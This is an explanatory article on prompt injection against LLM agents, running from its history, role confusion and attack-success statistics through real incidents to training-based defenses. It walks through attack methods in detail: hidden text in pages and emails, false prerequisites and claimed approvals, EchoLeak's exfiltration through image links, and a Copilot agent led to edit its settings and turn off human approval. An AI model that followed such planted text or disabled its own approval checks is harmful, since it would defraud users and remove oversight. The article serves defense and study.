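# Prompt injection, guardrails and human approval in deployed language models

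## What prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the software passes to the model as data, such as an email to summarise or a web page to search, and the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the software's user or developer. If the model can only write replies, the result is a bad reply, but companies also connect models to tools that send mail, run commands and move money, which the attacker can then use through the model.

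In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoned a translation task because the passage it was given contained an instruction to do something else. A warning in the prompt that the passage might contain tricks did not help. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and his post put the term into general use. The security firm Preamble had already reported the problem to OpenAI that May as "command injection", and a Twitter user had used the phrase "prompt-injection attack" in the same month.

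### The parts of a deployed assistant

A company's accounts department might use an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the mailbox where suppliers send their invoices, and it can look up and change supplier records and make payments. Someone emails under the name of a long-standing supplier to say that its bank details have changed. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or the sender may be a thief who owns the new account.

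A language model takes one input, a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words turned into numbers). The application around the model builds that sequence by joining text from several places. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions (what the assistant is for, which tools it has, how to behave). The user's request comes next, here from a clerk who wants this week's invoices paid. The application may add retrieved content, such as a contract from the company's document store. As the work goes on, it also adds tool results, which here include the full text of emails from anyone who knows the address.

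Developers call a model that works through a task in steps, and acts through software tools, an agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break its operation into six steps:

1. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request.
2. It may fetch documents from a database.
3. It may reason in writing about what to do next.
4. The model generates a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters.
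5. Other software executes the call.
6. The result goes back into the token sequence, and the loop returns to step 2.

To handle the clerk's request, the model might make an early tool call to search the mailbox. The mail software runs the search, and the application adds the results to the sequence, including the email about the bank details. The model generates its next tool call from everything in the sequence so far, so the stranger's words can now affect whether that call changes the supplier's record and which account the later payment goes to. The model only writes requests, and ordinary software carries them out, including any payment.

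In theory, these inputs are easy to sort by trust. Wang and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and the document database as partly trusted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, are stricter and distrust anything that neither the developer nor the user wrote, including the output of other agents and the agent's own saved memory. They add that even trusting the user's input can be a mistake. If the clerk pastes the suspicious email into the chat and asks the assistant to deal with it, the thief's text becomes part of the clerk's message.

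### Who is speaking?

An accounts department must distinguish an order from the finance director from the same order sent by a stranger. In a language model's token sequence, special markers record this kind of difference by dividing the text into roles. One marker opens the user's turn, for example, and another opens the output of a tool. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. The application writes the markers, and an attacker normally cannot.

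The markers are themselves only tokens. No separate mechanism uses them to deny authority to the text they enclose, so the model has to learn to treat that text differently, and it may learn something else. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested what models do learn. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in the markers for five different roles, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could only rely on the markers' effect on those activations.

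They then took things that real users had written in 200 conversations and placed them inside the markers for tool output. Despite the markers, across four models the classifier gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the words were a user's, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool. The model represents text that sounds like a user internally in much the same way as text from the user. Simply stating that the next lines come from the user also shifts the representation toward user text.

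This also affects behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles better. Still, the design would lead one to expect this result, because the markers and the style of the text are both evidence of who is speaking, and the attacker controls the style.

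### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older security problem called SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end that command early and start another. The database runs the second command because nothing in the query marks it as the visitor's text.

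The fix is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately. The command's structure is already set when the text arrives, so the text can only fill the slot. Nobody has to recognise malicious entries, because the database treats them like any other name.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because developers were building prompts the way they had built SQL queries, by joining strings. At first he hoped for the same remedy, an interface with separate fields for instructions and data. One OpenAI model already had such fields, but injections in the data field still worked. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original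 post saying that separate parameters looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that a database can keep code apart from data because a parser distinguishes the two, but that natural language offers no such distinction. "Please use the new account from now on" can be an instruction in one email and a quotation in another. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev and colleagues similarly note that today's models have no formal separation between passive data and active instructions, partly because developers built them to follow instructions wherever they occur in the input.

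In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the analogy with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. An engineer who takes the analogy at face value will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and may buy a product marketed as one.

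David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. The accounts assistant fits this description well, because the sender of the email isn't allowed to pay invoices and uses an assistant that is. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model remains confusable. Designers should therefore, in his view, limit the damage that confusion can do, or not use a model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

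Narisetty and colleagues do put prompt injection in one family with SQL injection, along with older flaws in which attackers' data overran a program's memory. That sounds like a disagreement with David C, but it is mostly one about emphasis. In their history of the family, better recognition of bad input never cured any of its members and a change of structure did. They conclude that the structure has to come from outside the model, which is close to his advice. (Whether all this adds up to a proof that no defence can be complete is a harder question.)

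### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. Goodside's translation examples were direct injections, as were the messages strangers used to take over a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that same September. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, file or email that the model later reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described this form and demonstrated working attacks on several systems. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. For agents, indirect injection is the more serious form because it harms users who have only made an ordinary request, such as asking for help with their email.

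A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. People confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections partly because the wording can be similar. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces definitions from a post by Willison (2024), in which jailbreaks attack the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Willison argues that an attack is not prompt injection unless the two kinds of text have been joined.

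Not everybody separates jailbreaking from prompt injection as Willison does. The security vendor Pillar Security notes that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language model applications and MITRE's ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Willison's distinction is more useful for choosing a defence, because a filter trained to spot requests for forbidden content will not flag an injection written as a polite email about a bank account.

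That email can also come in two versions. In one, the thief orders the assistant to update the record and pay at once. In the other, he falsely states that the supplier has a new account and leaves the assistant to infer what to do. The second version is ordinary invoice fraud, but it is also prompt injection, because text supplied as data leads the model to act against its user's wishes. It is also harder to defend against. Wang and colleagues observe that many real tasks are context-dependent, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to decide what to do from what it finds along the way. Ignoring everything in a supplier's email would protect the assistant from both versions, but would also prevent it from paying invoices.

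### Where a defence can stand

Developers can stop the payment in three places. They can train the model to ignore planted instructions. They can add guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that inspect what goes in or comes out and can block it. One guardrail might scan the email before the model reads it. Developers can also restrict the action itself. For example, a rule in the payment software might refuse any account number that came from an email, or hold the transfer until someone at the company has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

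Wang and colleagues sort the published defences in much the same way, into model, text and execution levels. Training depends on the model recognising the attack, and scanning depends on a scanner, usually a second model, recognising it. A rule applied to the action can hold even when the model is completely deceived, provided the rule covers the action the attacker wants.

### Attack success rate

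Researchers compare defences by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is carried out. A low rate for a single attempt can mislead, because an email costs nothing to send again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one gets through is

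1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, that comes to about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but published measurements suggest otherwise. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of an Anthropic model. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for the next version, Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

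| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% | Schneier |

The measured figures rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some tasks are more vulnerable than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, the average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each task will succeed at least once on only about 43% of them. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how fast risk grows with repeated attempts. It overstates the total risk for a mixture of tasks like this one, and can understate it when an attacker uses each failure to improve the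 next attempt.

An attack's success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that the same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Models are improving too. In the tests that Schneier quotes, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. But even a long run of failed attacks is evidence only about that kind of attack. In June 2026, Willison (2026) discussed a case in which some 6,000 attempts had all failed. If those attempts were independent and alike, they would put the success rate for that kind of attack below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. He thought the training behind such results was working, but still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

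## How an attack turns text into action

An attack success rate measures the end of a chain of events. In an indirect injection the chain has five stages:

1. **Placement.** The attacker puts text where the system may read it.
2. **Retrieval.** The application fetches the text while working for someone else and adds it to the model's token sequence.
3. **Influence.** The model treats the text as relevant to its task, and this changes what it writes next.
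4. **Action.** The model writes a tool call, or a reply that other software processes, and that software acts on it.
5. **Effect.** Data leaves the company, or something changes in a file, a record or an account.

The attacker carries out only the first stage and waits for the rest. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security firm Forcepoint, describes much the same sequence for web pages. Sewani adds that the harm depends on what the agent can do, so an agent that can make payments is a better target than one that can only summarise a page.

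An attack must succeed at every stage to do harm, so its chance of doing harm is no higher than the chance of success at its least likely stage. Attackers can improve their odds, including at retrieval. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a Python code library. Its makers filled it with search keywords about installing packages and fixing errors so that an agent looking for help with such a problem would be likely to find it.

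### Where an attacker can place text

An attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the responses of other software as places where an attacker can plant text instead. What the attacker gains varies considerably from one place to another.

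**Web pages** can reach many agents, and anyone can publish one, but the author can't choose whose agents visit. Software can also read parts of a page that people don't see, such as code comments, metadata, and text in the same colour as the background. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found about 70% of web injections in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Attackers don't need their own website, because they can post text on job boards and in comment sections on sites that other people trust.

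**Email** lets the attacker pick the victim. The message lands in a private mailbox, and an assistant may read it before any person does. Google (2025) names calendar invitations as a similar route. Emails can hide text just as web pages can, so someone who checks the message may see nothing wrong. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney demonstrated a hidden-text attack in a laboratory on a summariser that had no guardrails.

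**Documents** last longer, because once a colleague saves a supplier's contract or a job applicant's CV in the company's store, any later question on the same subject can bring it up. By then it may look like internal material.

Attackers can plant text in **code repositories**, the shared folders where programmers keep a project. They can put it in a source file or in an issue, a public note reporting a fault. The coding agents that read this text are unusually powerful because they can often run commands on the programmer's own machine. The 2026 survey cites an evaluation of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and other coding agents in which attacks succeeded 50 to 80% of the time.

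**Tool descriptions** are short texts describing what each tool does and when the model should call it. The application normally supplies them before the user asks for anything, so an attacker who writes or alters one doesn't have to wait for a search to retrieve it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that attackers can inject instructions into tools as well as data, and that some attacks may need no user input.

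**Skill files** contain instructions for a particular kind of job, and an agent loads them when that job comes up. An attacker who writes a skill file doesn't need to disguise instructions as data, because the agent is supposed to follow the file. A company that installs a stranger's skill file gives the stranger almost as much authority over the agent as a developer has.

**Long-term memory** consists of notes an agent saves for later sessions. If an injection gets the agent to save a false note, the note can mislead it weeks later, even if someone has deleted the email that carried the injection. An attacker who succeeds once therefore gets repeated chances to benefit.

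### What the text pretends to be

The crudest attacks openly order the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found an attempt to override the task in 99% of the injections they confirmed, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. But they searched for 3,963 set phrases, many of them variants of this order, so the 99% partly reflects how they searched.

Other attackers disguise the source of the text. Sewani found one payload (the planted text) enclosed in made-up system-override tags and containing an order to visit the site's administration page. Another included an imitation of an internal Anthropic control code, apparently to make the model refuse to answer. Such disguises exploit models' tendency to judge who is speaking partly by style, which Ye and colleagues measured.

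A false prerequisite instead presents the attacker's goal as a step in the user's own task. On the fake documentation page that Zscaler found, hidden text claimed that a missing licence key was causing an error and offered a key for $3. An agent trying to make the programmer's code work has a reason to pay. The text needn't contradict anything the programmer asked for, and developers do buy licence keys.

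An attacker can falsely claim that somebody with authority has already given permission. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text stating to automated advert reviewers that a compliance team had already validated it. Sewani found a false prohibition in a page with hidden text stating that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. A model usually can't check such claims from the text alone, which affects whether a complete defence is possible.

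Attackers combine these forms. The seller of the glasses put 24 injection attempts on a single page, hiding and wording them in different ways, so that a filter could catch most of them and still let one through.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their own email and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending an employee one email, an attack they called EchoLeak. Microsoft's public vulnerability record for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the record, which lists the cause as "Ai command injection" and the result as disclosure of information over a network.

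In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the message. Microsoft had placed an injection detector in front of the model, but the email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the detector missed it. The email also cited "compliance" as a reason not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have had no clue about the source of the trouble.

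Copilot couldn't send email, so the attackers got the data out through an image in its reply. The image's web address included the confidential data. To show an image, a chat window requests it from the server at that address, and the request includes the address, so the server received the data as well. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft's two protections against this both had gaps. An output filter removed links to outside sites but missed those written in one format. A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The chat window contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

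Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These repairs remove routes into and out of the system, so they would help even if the model got no better at recognising an instruction in an email.

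Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. "Weaponized" is a little strong, since the working attack was a demonstration by Aim Labs, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had used it.

### GitHub Copilot and the setting that removed approval

GitHub Copilot's agent mode writes files and runs commands inside a programmer's editor. By default, the programmer must approve certain actions, such as running a command, before the agent takes them. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* is a researcher's account of finding a way around that approval in 2025.

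Copilot could write files in the project folder without asking, and its changes took effect at once. That folder could also hold a settings file, and one experimental setting turned off every approval request. A planted instruction could therefore lead Copilot to change that setting and then run a command without approval. In the basic demonstration the command only opened a calculator, but the researcher also showed that an attacker could make Copilot download malware and connect the programmer's machine to a remote control server.

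After the model's mistake, the rest of the attack depended on an ordinary flaw in access control. The agent was allowed to edit the project, and that included the rules that limited what the agent could do. The approval requests worked as designed, but the agent could switch them off. The researcher found other files the agent could change to similar effect, including lists of automated tasks and connections to tool servers. The researcher also warned that one agent might rewrite the configuration of another in the same folder.

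The researcher reported the problem on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue and released a fix in its August updates. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the public record for CVE-2025-53773, rates its severity at 7.8 and lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12 as affected, although the published demonstration used a related editor, VS Code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 13 August. Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking site, reproduces a November 2025 post in which another researcher claimed to have bypassed the fix and referred to a further one under a second CVE number, but the post alone doesn't confirm that the first fix was insufficient.

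### What researchers found on the open web in 2026

In both Copilot cases, skilled researchers set out to make the whole chain work and succeeded. These cases don't show how often criminals try it, so several groups searched for payloads that other people had planted.

| Source | Where they looked | What they found | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, plus two internet-scanning services | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Up to 8% compliance in their own tests |
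| Google, April | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | No total given; malicious cases up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | None reported |
| Sewani, April | Live websites that Forcepoint monitors | 10 selected payloads | No victim named |
| Unit 42, March | Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring data | 12 described cases | No confirmed success against a deployed advert checker |
| Zscaler, July | Malicious websites | 2 campaigns | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |

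These payloads were rare. In the general web crawl, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight pages per million. Only about half of the passages that matched their search phrases were real injections, because people also quote the phrases in tutorials and news stories. Google's 32% rise is harder to interpret without a total, because it could mean an increase from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

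Most of the injections found were not criminal. Khodayari and colleagues attribute about 81% of those in the general crawl to the sites' own operators. In their whole collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Google found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, and businesses promoting themselves. One site owner tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files, but judged them mostly crude experiments or pranks.

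Sewani sees more danger in similar material. Forcepoint's ten payloads include attempts to obtain secret keys, delete what looks like a backup directory, collect a donation, and send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani argues that the exact amount and step-by-step directions show the PayPal payload was ready for use in an attack, and that wording shared between sites suggests organised tools. Neither inference is very strong, because a prankster can also write exact directions and anyone can copy a famous phrase. Adding the companies' findings together would also count the $5,000 payload twice, since Unit 42 had described it a month earlier.

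Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page was supplied as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markup. But these trials tested only whether injections influenced a summary, and many of the injections were meant only to produce nonsense. The rates of 50 to 80% for coding agents come from attacks that researchers designed to succeed, which probably explains much of the difference.

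Zscaler's test came closer to actual harm. Its researchers gave an agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, then sent it to the fake documentation page. Two Llama models and two Gemini models paid for the useless key. In the second campaign, a site impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and used hidden text to present itself as the authoritative address. One model accepted the site when the researchers supplied it among other sources, and a different model accepted it when they supplied it alone. None did when the researchers also supplied the real DeBank site.

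The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet doesn't show whether any agent outside the laboratory paid in the licence-key scam. The wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the page asked for. The page also took cards, and card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that such low prices might be deliberate, to keep payments within agents' spending limits.

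Still, low counts and a lack of known victims are a poor measure of the risk to an accounts department. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched public pages, largely for well-known phrases. A polite email about a new bank account contains none of those phrases and sits in a private mailbox that a web survey can't reach.

### The bank-details email, stage by stage

To submit his text, the thief needs only the address where suppliers send their invoices. He writes under the name of a real supplier, quotes a plausible invoice number, and gives a new bank account.

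When the clerk asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, the model searches the mailbox for each supplier and retrieves the thief's message along with the genuine ones, so the thief doesn't have to trigger the retrieval himself.

The assistant needs an account number to pay an invoice, so the email is plainly relevant. The thief does better to invent a prerequisite than to order the assistant to ignore all previous instructions, which might give him away. He writes that the old account has closed and that payments will bounce until somebody updates the record. Changing the record then looks like part of the job the clerk gave the assistant. A bolder thief adds that the finance director has already approved the change.

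The model then writes a tool call to update the supplier's record. The record software accepts it because the assistant has permission to edit suppliers. A second tool call pays the invoice, and the payment software looks up the account number in the record. This second call may contain nothing from the email, and the payment software cannot detect that the account number came from outside the company.

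The money goes to the thief, and deleting his email won't restore the old account number. Next month's payment will also go to him, without another injection, unless somebody corrects the record first.

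## Teaching the model to ignore planted instructions

The thief's email works when the model treats its text as a reason to change a supplier's record. A developer can try to prevent this by arranging the prompt so that the model is less likely to follow the email, or by training the model to ignore instructions in such material. Both approaches leave the decision with the model, so they make a bad payment less likely but don't rule it out.

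### Marking the email and repeating the request

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, changes how an application presents untrusted content, such as an email, to the model. In its simplest form, the application puts a marker before and after the email, and the system prompt tells the model to follow no instructions between the two. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can include it in the email and put instructions after it, outside the marked section. Another form, datamarking, puts an unusual character between all the words of the email, so the attacker can't end the marked section early. The application can also encode the email as a string of letters and digits for the model to decode. The encoded text looks nothing like an instruction, but weaker models make mistakes in decoding it. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside hardened system prompts and a detector,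 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Sandwiching relies on order instead. The application repeats the clerk's request after the email, so that the model reads an instruction from someone it should obey last. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a variant, which repeats the system prompt after the user's message, as a modest improvement that doesn't address indirect injection. An agent may also fetch the attacker's text after the repeated request, so that the model reads the attacker's text last. Repeating the request after every tool result would fix that, but it wouldn't help much with an email that fits the request. The clerk did ask the assistant to pay this supplier, so a reminder gives the model no reason to doubt the new account.

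A company can add either method to a rented model by changing a few lines of its own software. But the model may not have learned to respect the marks, and by 2024 researchers were training models to do so.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. They proposed ranking the developer first, then the user, then outside material such as tool results. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. For example, a clerk using the model can ask for this week's invoices in a different order if the system prompt doesn't forbid it, but the model shouldn't follow instructions in an email that conflict with the clerk's request.

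To train a model this way, developers rank the parts of the input, build examples in which different parts contain conflicting instructions, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. They also need examples without a conflict, or the model may learn to ignore users altogether. Wallace and colleagues generated their examples automatically. They reported that the trained model was much more robust, even to kinds of attack left out of the training, and lost very little of its ordinary ability.

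That work used GPT-3.5, and later researchers have refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and borrows the "no write up" rule from computer security, under which nothing at a lower level may alter anything at a higher one. It also treats violations near the top as worse than those near the bottom.

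Other work concerns how the model receives the ranking. Most methods supply it only at the input, with special marker tokens or a small numerical label added to each token. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that this limits the ranking's effect as it passes through the model's layers, and supplies the ranking again inside the model.

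All this depends on the application labeling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, rebuilds the attacker's content with more authority than it had when it arrived. If the accounts assistant saved a line from the thief's email in its notes, and the application loaded those notes into the system prompt the next morning, even a perfectly trained model would give that line the developer's authority.

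### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2024, is the training-based defence closest to the parameterised query. The application sends the instruction and the data in separate channels, each behind its own reserved marker, and a filter deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The filter is ordinary software, so it works whether or not the model can recognise an attack. Filtering matters because attackers forge markers. ChatInject, for instance, imitates a model's own chat formatting to make planted instructions look like user messages.

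The channels still end up in one token sequence, so the model has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* points out that a company copying the markers without the training would have no guarantee that they would work.

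StruQ shows the model only good answers. SecAlign, a successor from Chen and other colleagues, also shows it bad ones. Each training example has an input containing an injection, a preferred answer that does the user's task, and a rejected answer that does what the injection asks. Nobody has to judge the answers by hand, because the researchers planted the injection themselves and know which answer obeys it. The training method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

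−log σ(*β* × [*g*(preferred) − *g*(rejected)])

Here *g* is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* sets how much the difference counts. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket goes from 0 to log 4, about 1.39, and the loss falls. StruQ's training raises the probability of the good answer but never directly lowers that of the bad one.

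These pairs are easy to write when the thief orders the assistant to pay at once, but much harder when he only states that the supplier has a new account. An identical email might come from a supplier that really has changed accounts, and then the answer that uses the new number is the right one. The instruction hierarchy has the same problem, because it ranks instructions and the thief has supplied a false fact instead. SecAlign has a related problem with emails that claim permission.

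### Attacking and retraining

Attacks tailored to these early methods later broke them, and laboratories now aim to keep updating the attacks they use in training. Google DeepMind's security team had seen the need for this in its own tests, where baseline defences considerably reduced the success of basic attacks but did worse against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief.

Google DeepMind (2025) described its defence, "model hardening", in May of that year. The team used an automated system to write injections that worked against Gemini and targeted sensitive information, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. The team reported a lower attack success rate and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that the team runs continuously against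 past, current and future versions of Gemini.

OpenAI also trains a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI explains in *GPT-Red* (2026) that existing red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its faults, had become a bottleneck, and that its latest models had saturated the common tests. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI trains GPT-Red together with a group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and completing their original task. If defenders didn't have to complete the task, they could earn full reward by refusing to read email. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

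GPT-Red found working indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human red-teamers did. OpenAI also tested it on an AI-run vending machine built by Andon Labs. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a $100 item for $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. One of OpenAI's sample attack scenarios involves fraudulent payment instructions, which is close to the accounts department's problem.

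OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red and reported that it had a sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injection. But an accounts assistant mostly faces indirect injection, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher attack success rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came through tools and outside content.

### The rates that laboratories report

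Anthropic has published a series of tests on agents that operate a web browser. The first, on Opus 4.5, used an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. VentureBeat gives the May 2026 figures for Opus 4.8 from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the July figure for Opus 5.

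OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both the company's own GPT-Red test and an outside test in which Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The Gemini 4 figures come from Gray Swan's own tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Test | Added safeguards | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
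| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | Off | 8.0% per attempt | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | On | 1.4% per attempt | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments | Off | 31.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments | On | 0.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0% | The Decoder |
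| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | – | 0.21% per query | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 27.0% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 2.3% within 15 attempts | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 94.3% within 15 attempts | iAfrica |

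In the two older browser tests, much of the protection came from the added safeguards. Without them, nearly a third of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and a company that builds its own agent on such a model may not get the safeguards Anthropic adds to its browser product. The rise in the attack success rate from 8.0% to 31.5% probably reflects a stronger attacker more than a weaker model, since Sonnet 4.6 did even worse in the later test, at 50.7%.

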